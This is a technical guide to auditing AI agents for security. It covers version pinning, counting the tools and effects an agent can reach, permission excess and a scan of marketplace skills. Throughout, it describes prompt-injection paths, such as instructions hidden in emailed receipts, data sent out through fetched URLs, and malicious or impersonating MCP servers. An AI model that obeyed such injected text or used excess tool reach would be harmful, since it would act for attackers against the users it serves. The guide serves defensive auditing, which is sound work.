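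A side experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how much behaviour varies. Ying and colleagues ran 76 pairs of tests to measure the overhead of recording events. The two runs in each pair used the same prompt, model settings, seed and image, with recording on for only one of them. In 13 pairs, the runs failed a check that compared their tool calls and outcomes. Setting a seed made no visible difference. About one in six pairs failed for both the two seeded targets (5 of 30) and the others (8 of 46). The samples are small, and the recording itself may have caused some of the failures, but an auditor still shouldn't expect a seed to make an agent's behaviour repeatable.

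The counts of packages, permissions and tools don't depend on sampling, so a second auditor should be able to reproduce them exactly from a good record. Results of live attacks can vary between runs, so the auditor should run each attack several times and report how often it succeeded.

Saving a trace, a record of the events in each run, also helps. AgentTriage works out from a trace what the agent did and whether it broke the rules. It doesn't call a language model, so the same trace always gives the same answer. Another auditor can then check the analysis even if nobody can reproduce the run. Recomputing results from saved data doesn't show that a fresh run would agree, as Kapner and colleagues point out about their own scan.

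### What pinning costs

Keeping a pinned copy for an audit requires little more than disk space. Pinning the version that people use every day is a harder decision, because a pin also keeps known flaws in place. For example, someone who had pinned the AutoGen Studio pre-release 0.4.3.dev1 kept the vulnerable route and had no fixed package to move to, so the remedy was to switch to the source code at commit b047730 or later.

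Pinning versions also protects against attacks that arrive as updates. In 2025, coding agents automatically installed a malicious release of nx, a JavaScript build tool. The release stole SSH keys and API tokens. Installing from an older lockfile would not have fetched it. The protection fails if the agent regenerates the lockfile, which a coding agent may do when asked to repair a broken build.

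Pinning only the direct dependencies still allows the versions of indirect dependencies to change. If the weather agent pins its spreadsheet package, but that package accepts any recent version of a compression library, a compromised release of the library can still be installed. A lockfile prevents this by fixing the library's version as well, but it doesn't ensure that the version is safe. If the first installation included malicious code, every later installation from the lockfile will include it too.

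For a deployed agent, a full lockfile is probably best, provided somebody updates it on a schedule and applies security fixes sooner. A short delay before adopting ordinary releases gives other people time to notice a bad one, but the delay should not apply to a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using. For an agent exposed to outside text, a pin that nobody reviews is arguably worse than none, because the list of published flaws in the pinned versions only gets longer.

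### Pinning, re-auditing and comparing two versions

The following steps produce a record that another auditor can use:

1. Identify the target by commit or image digest, and write down the release number beside it for human readers.
2. Install it once, save the lockfile with hashes, and keep copies of the package files in case a publisher deletes them.
3. Look through the configuration for "latest", other movable tags and packages without a version. Write down the version that each one currently resolves to. In the audit copy, replace the tag with that version.
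4. Save the tool list from every MCP server. For local servers and skills, hash the code too. Mark remote servers and hosted models as unpinned, with the date.
5. Save the settings, the harness version, the model identifier, the operating system and the list of other services on the machine.
6. Run the scanner from a recorded commit, with a saved copy of the vulnerability database, and keep the raw output.
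7. Ask a colleague to rebuild the installation on a clean machine from the record alone. If the colleague's lists differ, something is missing from the record.

People often skip the last step, but it is the only real test of whether the audit can be repeated.

A new audit is due whenever a pinned item changes, including a setting or permission. Hosted models and remote servers can change without notice, so they need scheduled checks. Unchanged packages also need rescanning from time to time, because researchers keep finding flaws in old code.

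To compare two versions, the auditor should scan both with the same scanner and the same copy of the database. Reusing the figures from an old report can mislead. Take an imaginary weather agent that its owner audited in June and then upgraded in September:

| Version of the agent | Date of the database | Known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| June | June | 9 |
| June | September | 13 |
| September | September | 6 |

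The two original reports would show a drop from 9 vulnerabilities to 6, so the upgrade would appear to have removed three. Scanning the June version again with the September database gives 13, so the real drop is seven. The four additional vulnerabilities were already in the June version when it was first scanned, but nobody had published them yet.

Everything else should stay the same between the two scans, including the settings, accounts and enabled tools. If the new version changes a default, the auditor can scan that version twice, once with the old setting and once with the new, to separate the effect of the new code from the effect of the new default.

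The auditor should then compare the lists item by item. If the September version drops a tool for reading the calendar and gains one for deleting files, the number of tools stays the same, but an attacker who controls the model's output can now do more damage.

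## Counting the actions an agent can reach

One agent can have several correct tool counts, so a count of its reachable actions depends on which tools are included. Its source code may define 34 tools, its developer may have enabled only 14 of them, and its harness may require a person's approval before running the riskiest ones. Two auditors could correctly report 34 and 5 tools for the same agent if the first counted every defined tool and the second counted only enabled tools that run without approval.

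### Five counts for one agent

Auditors can avoid this confusion by saying which of five counts they mean. Each count after the first includes only tools from the one before it.

1. Present in the code: the agent's source, its framework or one of its MCP servers defines the tool, whether or not anybody uses it.
2. Registered in this configuration: the developer or a settings file has attached the tool to the agent.
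3. Shown to the model: the harness puts the tool's description into the context at some point in a session.
4. Executable without human approval: if the model calls the tool, the harness runs it without asking anyone.
5. Executable on arguments that outside text can influence: the tool also takes at least one argument that the model writes after reading outside material.

In this hypothetical example, an expenses agent at a small company reads receipts that suppliers email, enters them in a spreadsheet and pays the bills. The example's numbers are also invented.

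| Count | Tools | Tools that drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the code | 34 | |
| Registered in this configuration | 14 | 20 that came with the framework or that the developer stopped using |
| Shown to the model | 12 | Delete a file; delete a spreadsheet |
| Executable without human approval | 8 | Pay a supplier; send an email; run a Python script; overwrite a spreadsheet |
| Executable on arguments that outside text can influence | 5 | Get today's date; get exchange rates; back up the spreadsheet |

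The remaining five tools read a file, search the mailbox, fetch a web page, add a row to the spreadsheet and save a note to memory. Someone who hides an instruction in a receipt could make the agent use any of them without an employee seeing a prompt.

The three tools that drop out at the last step take no arguments from the model, but an injected instruction can still trigger them. If each backup replaced the previous one, an attacker could destroy a good copy just by making the agent call the backup tool at the wrong moment. An auditor should therefore report both counts, the eight tools that run without approval and the five whose arguments an attacker can influence.

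The number of tools shown to the model depends on how the harness treats forbidden ones. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that shows the model only the tools the agent's grants cover. Another harness might show a forbidden tool and refuse the call. The two would give different counts at this step even if they allowed the same actions.

The number of tools that run without approval depends on the permission mode. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness with four modes. Read-only mode allows only reading and searching. Workspace-write mode allows controlled file edits but asks before broad shell or network actions. Full-access mode allows ordinary operations but keeps checks on high-risk ones. Plan mode allows inspection but no writing to files or memory. In a read-only mode like the one in *Agentao*, the expenses agent could run at most five tools instead of eight. The auditor should state the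 mode next to the count.

Approval also helps only if people read what they approve. If the company's employees click "yes" out of habit, the 12 tools shown to the model are a better measure of what an attacker could do than the 8 that run without approval.

### Why one shell can outweigh twenty tools

A shell tool adds only one to each of these counts, however much an attacker could do with it.

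Even for a small agent, the number of tools can be a poor measure of what the agent can do. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a harness with five tools: one each to read, write and delete a file, one to run a Python script, and one to end the task. The Python scripts can also read and write the workspace files, so if the developer removed the file-writing tool, the count would fall to four but the agent could still write files. The tool that ends the task is included in the count, although it has no outside effect. A sandbox blocks the scripts from the network, so the Python tool can't send the files anywhere. If the sandbox allowed network access, the same five tools could be used to send files out.

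*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) gives a larger example from one session of a commercial coding agent. The model could see 43 of the harness's 143 tools at the start and could load the other 100 through a search operation. Takashita sorted the tools into ten kinds of effect, such as writing a file, reaching the network and contacting a person. The 43 tools visible at the start already covered all ten kinds.

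For each of ten kinds of effect, Takashita removed every tool that could produce it except the shell. Five effects remained available through the shell: writing files, starting processes, reaching the network, changing the code repository and reading secrets stored in the environment. The other five, including publishing and contacting a person, disappeared because they needed credentials that the shell didn't have. Removing the shell alone eliminated only one effect, reading the secrets, because other tools could still produce the rest.

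This inventory covers a single session, and the agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions. It also doesn't record which calls the harness would have stopped for approval. Classifying the other tools differently could change the exact figures, but the shell would still have wide reach.

### Counting effects beside tools

An auditor can deal with the unit problem by reporting two numbers, one for tools and one for effects. A short list of effects is easier to apply consistently than a long one. These five cover most of what an attacker would want:

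- read files or other stored data
- write, change or delete them
- run code
- send data out of the system
- spend money

The following rule assigns them:

1. For each tool, mark every effect it can have on any arguments the harness accepts, whatever the tool's name suggests.
2. For a tool that runs code, mark every effect that the code can have with the files, network access and credentials available to it.
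3. Count each effect once for the whole agent, and note how many tools provide it.
4. Give the number of effects at the same level as the number of tools, for example among the tools that run without approval.

A tool can have effects that its name doesn't suggest. An agent that fetches a web page sends the address to the page's owner, so an attacker can steal text by getting the agent to put it in the address. The expenses agent's web tool therefore counts as a way to send data.

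| Effect | Among the 12 tools shown to the model | Among the 8 that run without approval | Among the 5 with arguments that outside text can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run code | Yes | No | No |
| Send data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spend money | Yes | No | No |
| Total effects | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the developer turns off the approval prompt for Python scripts. The number of tools that run without approval rises only from 8 to 9. The number of effects rises from 3 to 4, or to 5 if a script can read the password for the payment account. In that case, a script can make a payment without using the payment tool, so the approval prompt on that tool no longer protects the money.

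*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) attaches this kind of information to the tool itself. It labels each tool as pure (it only computes a result), read, write, or destructive (it makes a change that nobody can undo). Each tool also has a footprint, a record of which resources it reads and writes. The destructive label is a useful addition to the five effects, since deleting a file is usually worse than adding a row to a spreadsheet. The labels don't replace the list, though, because fetching a web page would probably count as a read, which would miss the data that leaves with the request.

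### Extracting the tools from source code

Static analysis usually takes five steps to produce a list of tools.

1. Parse the source. A parser turns each file into a syntax tree, which identifies the functions, calls and arguments in the text.
2. Recognize the framework's ways of declaring tools. A LangChain developer can put the marker `@tool` above an ordinary function. According to *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, CrewAI developers attach collections of tools to agents or tasks, while AutoGen developers register functions between the agents that converse and those that execute. Semantic Kernel exposes the methods of plugins. An analyzer needs rules for each of these forms.
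3. Resolve names. If an agent's definition contains `tools=[send_email]`, the analyzer has to find where the program defined `send_email`, which may be in another file and under another name.
4. Build a graph whose nodes are the agents, tools, prompts, memory stores and approval rules. Its edges show what belongs to which agent, where execution can pass and where data can flow.
5. Trace values that the model chooses, such as a file name or a command, to sensitive operations inside the tools. Programmers call this taint analysis.

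*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example program with two agents. A research agent has one tool, for searching the web, and can hand its task over to an operations agent. The operations agent has a tool that sends email, which always requires approval. The research agent's own tool list gives a count of one. The graph also contains an edge for the handover and another from the operations agent through the approval rule to the email tool, so the research agent can reach two tools, one of which needs approval.

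The AgentFlow analyzer turns the last step into a search of the graph. It reports a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive tool *c* together if three conditions hold:

- data can flow from *p* to *a*, perhaps through other agents or shared memory
- execution can pass from *a* to *c*
- *a* can supply the arguments of *c*

These steps produce some of the five counts better than others. Recognizing declarations finds the tools present in the code, and resolving names finds the registered tools, as long as the code determines which tools are registered. The graph includes approval rules that the developer wrote into the program, but it can't include a permission mode that the user picks when starting the agent. Tracing estimates which tools take arguments that outside text can influence.

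### Three analyzers and their accuracy

AgentFlow recognizes 143 constructs in five frameworks: OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain with LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, about 70% of which used LangChain or LangGraph. In 238 of the 5,399 projects, it found a path from a prompt to a sensitive tool. The reachable tools could send data out in 129 projects, access files in 74 and run commands or code in 41, with some projects in more than one group.

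Two of the researchers checked 100 of AgentFlow's reports by reading the source code and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but the operation at the end was less dangerous than AgentFlow reported, such as a database query that could only read. Those 25 paths are still correct results for counting reachable actions, so only 2 of the 100 reports were wrong for that purpose, although nobody confirmed the paths by running the agents.

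AgentFlow also misses some risks. The researchers inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow hadn't flagged, and found nine missed risks. The causes included tools attached at runtime and developers' own wrappers around commands. The researchers don't say how many such agents the 5,399 projects contain, so the sample can't show what share of all risks AgentFlow missed. AgentFlow covers only Python programs built on the five frameworks, so it can't analyze products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw.

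AgentSecGraph, the analyzer in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, looks for sensitive operations in the code, such as running a command or deleting a file, and then searches backward for values that could influence them. It found 23,866 candidate operations in 67 repositories from 11 agent ecosystems. For 41% of them, it found evidence that an agent-facing or outside value could influence the operation, and for 13%, it found evidence of a possible safeguard.

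The total of 23,866 counts candidates, not tools or reachable actions. AgentSecGraph connected only 749 of them, about 3%, to a framework's own constructs. Many of the others may be in code that the model can't call. The 41% figure depends heavily on the kind of operation. It was 84% for writing files but 2% for controlling a browser, and the paper attributes such differences partly to what the analyzer can detect.

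Nobody has published AgentSecGraph's precision (the share of its findings that are correct) or recall (the share of real operations it finds). The researchers listed 344 operations for measuring these but had not finished labeling them. They reproduced 22 behaviors in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from qualifying as vulnerabilities. AgentSecGraph traces values only within a small part of the program at a time, and it analyzes TypeScript and JavaScript less well than Python. On the same five repositories, an earlier version of the scanner found 531 candidates and a later one found 508.

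*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an analyzer that looks for flaws in an agent's code and settings. It recognizes 12 ways of declaring a tool and reads nine formats of MCP configuration file. This helps count registered tools, because developers often list MCP servers in a configuration file rather than in the code. On a benchmark of 22 samples, the analyzer found 40 of the 42 known flaws and raised 6 false alarms, while Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10 of the flaws.

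The same researchers built both Agent Audit and the benchmark, and the tool has done less well in other tests. For *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Agent Audit on two open-source projects, checked its findings by hand, and confirmed none in Langflow and three in Aider. Some of the false alarms were dummy passwords in test files. They had an interest in the result because they were presenting a rival system, which confirms flaws by triggering them, but anyone can easily check the dummy passwords.

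| Analyzer | Test set | Accuracy | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 5,399 Python projects | 73 of 100 reports were vulnerabilities; 9 misses in 100 unreported agents | Other languages and frameworks; custom wrappers; tools attached at run time |
| AgentSecGraph | 67 repositories | No precision or recall figure | Values that travel far through a program; weak on TypeScript and JavaScript; permissions |
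| Agent Audit | 22 samples with 42 flaws | 40 found, 6 false alarms | Values that pass between functions; only text patterns for TypeScript and JavaScript |

The accuracy figures can't be used to rank the analyzers, because AgentFlow was tested on paths from prompts to tools and Agent Audit on flaws, including exposed passwords. AgentFlow is the best fit for counting actions in a Python agent built on one of the five frameworks it supports, since it outputs a graph of agents and the tools they can reach. AgentSecGraph is better suited to finding operations hidden inside tools, which helps with the list of effects. Other analyzers have narrower uses. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) mentions work by Adam and colleagues that summarizes the effects of tools and checks for sandboxes, as well as AgentRaft, which maps calls across tools to find excessive data sharing.

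### Listing the tools of a running agent

An auditor can instead start the agent and record what it has and does. The auditor should use test accounts and an isolated machine, because starting a local MCP server runs that server's code.

1. Start the agent in the pinned configuration and ask every MCP server for its list of tools. Agent Audit has an `inspect` command that does this without calling any of the tools. It also compares the names of tools on different servers, since a malicious server can imitate another server's tool.
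2. Save the first request that the harness sends to the model. It contains the tool descriptions that the model sees at the start.
3. Use any search or loading feature, and save the tool descriptions that it adds. In the session that Takashita examined, an auditor who skipped this step would have recorded 43 tools instead of 143.
4. Give the agent a varied set of tasks and log every call.

The log needs more than tool names. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes entries that record whether the model or a script made the request, what capability it asked for, and whether the harness or a person allowed it. Refused requests go into the log too. With these entries, an auditor can see which calls ran without approval.

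Recording the changes each action makes also matters, because a log of tool names alone can make a harmful action look harmless. *SABER* (2026) tests coding agents in a sandbox and logs their shell commands, their tool calls and the resulting changes to files. In one of its examples, the model can choose between a tool that relocates files and one that reclaims space. Both look reasonable for the task, but the second deletes a cache directory that other work shares.

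### Why the two lists disagree

Static counts tend to be too high. An analyzer can't predict what a model will do, so AgentFlow includes every path that the program permits. The source also contains code that the agent never runs in normal use, such as tests and maintenance scripts. The graph may omit protections that depend on the user's settings.

Lv and colleagues report that AgentFuzz, a program that finds sensitive operations by static analysis and then writes prompts to trigger them, found 171 chains of calls leading to 44 sensitive operations in Aider. The researchers discarded the chains that were outside Aider's normal workflow or gave an attacker no meaningful opening, so 171 is not a count of what an attacker can do. AgentFuzz then generated 30 test messages from the remaining chains, and none of them reached a sensitive operation. The operations may still be reachable, because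 AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, while Lv and colleagues confirmed eight vulnerabilities in Aider with conversations of up to five turns.

Counts based on call logs tend to be too low, because the logs contain only the calls the model made in tasks the auditor thought of. If no test receipt leads to a payment, the payment tool won't appear in the log, although an attacker could still get the agent to call it. Longer testing reduces the undercount but can't eliminate it. The list of tools that the harness offers is more complete, since it doesn't depend on which tools the model called.

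Static analysis can also undercount. The email tool in the AgentFlow example comes from a remote MCP server, and the source code contains only a label and an address for it. The code doesn't show how many tools the server offers, and the server's owner can add more at any time. Programs can also build a function's name at run time and then call it. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) notes that analysis of syntax trees misses such calls. Skills are even harder to analyze, because part of what they can do is described in written instructions. The paper's method uses a language model to read those instructions, which can introduce errors.

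### Reconciling the static and run-time lists

The auditor should compare the two lists and account for every difference. Each entry should include the tool's source as well as its name, because two servers can each offer a tool called `search`.

| In the static list | In the run-time list | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The tool is registered and on offer | Count it, and test whether it needs approval |
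| Yes | No | Unused code, a setting that is off, or a tool that loads later | Check the settings, then request the tool from the harness directly |
| No | Yes | A remote server, a custom wrapper or an unsupported language | Add the tool, and trace its arguments by hand |
| No | No, but its effect appears in the system's logs | A script or package acted without a tool call | Find the code responsible and record the effect |

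The auditor can request a tool directly by replacing the model with a short script that outputs the tool call. The harness then runs the tool, asks for approval or refuses. The result is the same every time and doesn't depend on whether the model would fall for an attack. The test also checks whether hiding a tool from the model provides any protection. If the harness runs a tool that it never showed to the model, an attacker who knows the tool's name may be able to get the agent to call it.

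To check whether outside text can influence a tool's arguments, the auditor puts a marker, such as the name of a nonexistent supplier, into a test receipt and searches the log for it. If the marker appears in the arguments, outside text can influence them. Such influence is still possible if the marker doesn't appear, and the static trace is then the better evidence.

Suppose the analyzer lists 13 registered tools for the invented expenses agent. It misses the tool that saves notes to memory, because the developer registered it through a custom wrapper. The running harness shows the model 12 tools, including the one for notes but neither of the two that delete things. Eleven tools are in both lists, two are only in the static list and one is only in the run-time list, which makes 14 in all, more than either method finds alone.

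The auditor then has the script request the two deletion tools, and the harness blocks both. They still count as registered tools but not as tools shown to the model. During twenty test tasks, the agent called only seven tools and never made a payment. When the script requests a payment, the harness prompts for approval, so the payment tool counts among the 12 shown to the model but not among the 8 that run without approval.

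Some differences will remain unexplained, especially in a large agent with remote servers. The auditor should then give two numbers for each count: the tools that a test has confirmed and the tools that nobody could rule out. If the auditor lists 8 tools as confirmed and 3 as unresolved, the agent's owner knows which three to investigate or switch off.

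## Counting tool permissions

A count of reachable actions shows that an agent can read files, but not which files. That depends on permissions, a word people use for four different things: what a tool's author declares, what the harness enforces, what the operating system or account allows, and what the task needs. An auditor who confuses them can easily report that a tool can read only receipts when it can open every file its user owns.

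### Four senses of permission in one file-reading tool

Suppose the invented expenses agent runs on a bookkeeper's laptop and gets its file-reading tool from a local MCP server. The bookkeeper asks the agent to enter this month's receipts.

| Sense of "permission" | For the file-reading tool | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Declared by the author | The description says that the tool reads receipts in the expenses folder | 900 |
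| Enforced by the harness | A rule allows calls for any path in the Documents folder | 6,000 |
| Allowed by the operating system | The server can open whatever the bookkeeper's account can, including saved passwords | 80,000 |
| Needed by the task | This month's receipts | 40 |

The declaration is the author's own statement, and no program checks it against the tool's behavior, so it doesn't limit what the tool can open. The harness enforces its rule by checking the path in each tool call and refusing any path outside Documents. But the server runs with all of the bookkeeper's file permissions, so it can still open any of the 80,000 files if it handles paths incorrectly or its publisher is malicious.

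An attacker who controls only the model's output can reach 6,000 files if the server works as described, while an attacker who controls the server can reach 80,000. Running the server in a container that holds only this month's receipts would limit both attackers to 40 files.

Many harnesses have no path rules and only ask the user to approve the call. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), MCP harnesses ask before every call by default, but users can turn on an auto-run mode for all tools or selected ones. A server can also prompt the user through the harness, if the harness supports this. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) observes that the MCP specification doesn't define whether a server that can't prompt the user should proceed or refuse. The auditor should note which program asks for approval and what happens when it can't.

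For a tool that uses an online account, the permissions to count are the account's access rights rather than the operating system's. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a tool that can retrieve any record in a company's Salesforce account but needs only the sales opportunities.

### Excess permission

Excess permission is the set of operations that the controls allow but the tool does not need. If A is the set of allowed operations and N is the set of needed operations, the excess is A \ N. For the file-reading tool, the excess is 6,000 − 40 = 5,960 files if the attacker controls only the model's output, and 80,000 − 40 = 79,960 files if the attacker controls the server.

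Subtracting the totals works only if the tool can open everything it needs. Suppose one of the 40 receipts is on a shared drive that the bookkeeper's account can't open. The excess is then 79,961 files, but subtraction would still give 79,960 and hide the missing receipt, so comparing the lists is safer.

*My Credentials, Please* gives a formal version of this comparison. For a tool *t*, Reach(*t*) is the set of all file reads and writes that an attacker could cause by influencing the tool's arguments. B(*t*; *d*) is the set that the tool's description and its deployment *d* justify. The tool has excess reach if

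Reach(*t*) ⊈ B(*t*; *d*),

that is, if at least one operation in the first set is missing from the second. This test ignores files that the server could open but that no argument leads to. It therefore suits an audit of prompt injection better than an audit of malicious servers.

A tool's needs can be judged by its current task or by its whole job. This month's task needs 40 files, but the job covers all 900 in the expenses folder. The job is the better standard for most deployed agents, because their permissions stay the same from one task to the next. By that standard, the tool has access to either 5,100 or 79,100 more files than it needs.

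Counting a tool's excess permissions requires deciding what access its job needs. *My Credentials, Please* treats launch settings, documented folders and the developer's own path checks as strong evidence of that need, and a tool's name as weak evidence. A language model drafted a boundary for each tool, and the researchers checked that the tool still worked inside it. They confirmed 150 cases in which a tool could go beyond its boundary, but they didn't measure how often the boundaries were right, and a boundary that is too tight makes legitimate access count as excess.

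The number of files is also a poor guide to harm, because one file of saved passwords could matter more than 5,000 old invoices. It is usually clearer to list the excess by folder, account or type of data, and to name anything sensitive.

*MCP-38* describes servers that request more access as they gain features but never give any up when those features are removed. It also warns that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined permissions of all its tools. To measure that combined access, the auditor should merge the tools' permission lists before counting. Otherwise, a folder that three tools can read will count three times.

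### Counting the risky tools that a model can see

An agent can also be shown more tools than its current step requires. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats every tool shown to the model as temporary authority. On this view, a payment tool is excess authority while the agent is only reading receipts.

Their method gives each tool a risk level. A low-risk tool only reads or computes. A medium-risk tool changes the user's data, but the change is reversible or has limited consequences. A high-risk tool transfers money or does something irreversible or visible to outsiders. Medium- and high-risk tools also have authorization conditions, which are facts the system must establish before using the tool, such as a confirmed recipient for an email.

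Let V be the set of tools that the model can see at one step and *s* the set of facts established so far. For each tool *t*, let ρ(*t*) be its risk level and α(*t*) its authorization conditions. The three measures are:

- Risky tools in view: AS(V) = |{*t* ∈ V : ρ(*t*) is medium or high}|
- Risky tools in view without authorization: UE(V) = |{*t* ∈ V : ρ(*t*) is not low, and α(*t*) ⊈ *s*}|
- Risk-weighted sum: WAS(V) = Σ *w*(ρ(*t*)) over all *t* in V, where *w* is 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high

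The vertical bars mean "the number of tools in this set". Here is the calculation for a moment when the expenses agent can see six tools:

| Tool | Risk | Condition | Established? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Low | None | | 0 |
| Search the mailbox | Low | None | | 0 |
| Add a row to the spreadsheet | Medium | Spreadsheet chosen | Yes | 1 |
| Save a note to memory | Medium | Note approved | No | 1 |
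| Send an email | High | Recipient confirmed | Yes | 4 |
| Pay a supplier | High | Payment confirmed | No | 4 |

Four tools are medium- or high-risk, so AS = 4. Two of those four lack authorization, so UE = 2. The weighted sum is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10.

If the harness hides the payment tool until an employee confirms a payment, the results fall to 3, 1 and 6. If it hides the memory tool instead, they fall to 3, 1 and 9. Only the weighted sum shows that hiding the payment tool matters more. Iyer and Babu say they chose a weight of 4 for high-risk tools because it is the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk tool outweigh two medium-risk ones, but 3 would also do that.

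The file-reading tool adds nothing to any of the three measures, even though it can open the bookkeeper's saved passwords. An unrestricted shell would add at most 4 to the weighted sum, the same as the email tool. An auditor who uses these formulas should therefore also work out each tool's excess permission.

### Checking that the agent can still do its job

A harness could bring all three measures to zero by hiding every medium- and high-risk tool, but the agent would then be useless for many tasks. Iyer and Babu use two further measures to detect this problem.

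Gold-tool exposure is the share of steps at which the tool needed next is visible to the model. If a task takes four steps and the right tool is missing at one of them, exposure is 3/4, or 0.75. The over-block rate is the share of tasks requiring authorization that fail because the harness never showed the model a tool the task legitimately needed. If one of 20 such tasks fails because the payment tool never appears, the rate is 1/20, or 0.05.

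Iyer and Babu tested several ways of choosing which tools to show an agent, using 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), looks for a sequence of tools that leads to the goal, avoids risky sequences where it can, and hides medium- and high-risk tools until their conditions are met. The setting λ controls how strongly it avoids risk.

| Tools shown to the model | Risky tools per step | Weighted sum per step | Unauthorized exposures per task | Gold-tool exposure | Over-block rate | Tasks completed |
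|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Every tool whose inputs are ready | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Next tool on the shortest route | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 100% |
| RACG, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 89% |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 100% |

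The number of unauthorized exposures can exceed the number of risky tools because the table adds up exposures over a whole task. RACG with λ = 0.5 looks best on exposure alone, with the fewest risky tools in view and the lowest weighted sum, but it blocked half of the tasks that required authorization and was the worst setting for getting work done.

The large drop from showing all tools to showing only a few is convincing, since most tasks need only a few tools. The zero for unauthorized exposure is less impressive, because RACG hides exactly the tools that this measure counts. It also depends on the benchmark's loose definition of authorization, under which reading an email is enough to authorize deleting it, even if no person agreed. The researchers wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves and haven't yet tried the method on an independent benchmark.

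The main test used a scripted agent that followed any injected instruction if the required tool was visible. RACG with λ = 2 blocked all of the attacks, both in this test and with seven real models. When the attacker could forge the authorization, a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

### What 6,309 skills can do and what they declare

Iyer and Babu could assign a risk level to every tool because they built the test. An auditor of third-party software has to rely on the author's declaration or examine the software itself. Pandey and colleagues compared the declarations with the software for the 6,309 marketplace skills in their study of exposure and malice.

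Pandey and colleagues sampled 3,947 skills from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub, in bands by GitHub stars or downloads, and scanned them in July and August 2026. The skills came from 2,392 publishers. They didn't select skills that looked suspicious. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills but ran only 4,287 suspicious ones, and a sample like that can't show how much access ordinary skills have.

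Each skill went through two stages:

1. A language model read every file in the skill and listed what the skill could do. It was Claude Haiku 4.5 for 5,791 skills and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the other 518. Simple programs also looked for signs of trouble, such as passwords in the code and invisible characters.
2. An agent used the skill in an isolated sandbox, which recorded its processes, tool calls and network traffic. All but three of the skills went through this stage. For most of them, a model from a different company then assessed the record.

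| Capability | Inferred from the files | Observed in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Run shell commands | about 50% | 8% |
| Write files | 31% | 41% |
| Send data over the network | 31% | 5% |
| Read passwords or other credentials | 13% | 5% |

Half the skills could reach a shell, but only about one in twelve used one in the sandbox. Pandey and colleagues explain that a single session runs few of a skill's functions, and they treat the sandbox figures as lower limits.

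That explanation is plausible, but the sandbox figures may also include things that the skills didn't cause. File writing was more common in the sandbox than in the static reading, perhaps because the test agent wrote files of its own. The shell figure is even more doubtful. Most skills had no control run, and in the smaller group that did, every control run showed shell use and reading of environment variables. The paper reports shell use for 518 skills and reading of environment variables for 518, exactly the number of skills that Claude Sonnet read. If these are the same skills, the one-in-twelve figure may reflect how the researchers tested one batch more than what the skills do.

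For declarations, the study looked at a field in each skill's header where the author can list tools. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 (13%) listed any. Pandey and colleagues compared those lists with the capabilities that the model had found:

- 457 skills (59%) left out something they could do.
- 304 (39%) listed something they didn't appear to need.
- 166 (22%) matched.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because 157 skills had both errors. The comparison covers only five types of capability because the field can't be used to declare access to credentials or environment variables.

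The study also found that 2,871 skills had dependencies and that 2,830 of those left at least one unpinned.

Here is how the verdicts on malicious intent compare with the exposure levels:

| Verdict on intent | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious or malicious | 0 | 23 | 127 | 188 |

Among skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict and 315 were flagged. A marketplace that reviewed only the flagged skills would miss four in five of these.

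It is hard to know how much to trust the exposure levels. Pandey and colleagues haven't published their prompts or scoring rubric, so nobody outside the team can check why a skill was rated "critical". When they rescanned 89 skills, the verdict on intent stayed the same 84% of the time. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since three of the five researchers work for Metano Labs, the company that built the scanner. The benign verdicts have better support. Reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats, which puts the likely miss rate below about 2.1%. There is no comparable figure for how many flagged skills were actually malicious.

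The count of 770 declarations is the most dependable result, because anyone with the same files could repeat it without the company's rubric.

### Why a declaration may not be a limit

A skill's tool list pre-approves the listed tools rather than restricting the agent to them. In at least one major agent, the harness runs listed tools without prompting the user for approval, while every other tool remains available. Suppose a skill for formatting invoices lists only the file-reading tool, but its instructions include running a script. The agent can still call the shell, and the harness will handle that call under its usual rules.

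Adding a tool to this list increases what the agent can do without approval. An auditor who treated the list as a limit would record one permission and miss the agent's shell access. The list therefore belongs with the harness's approval settings, alongside the broad grants that Kapner and colleagues found in configuration files.

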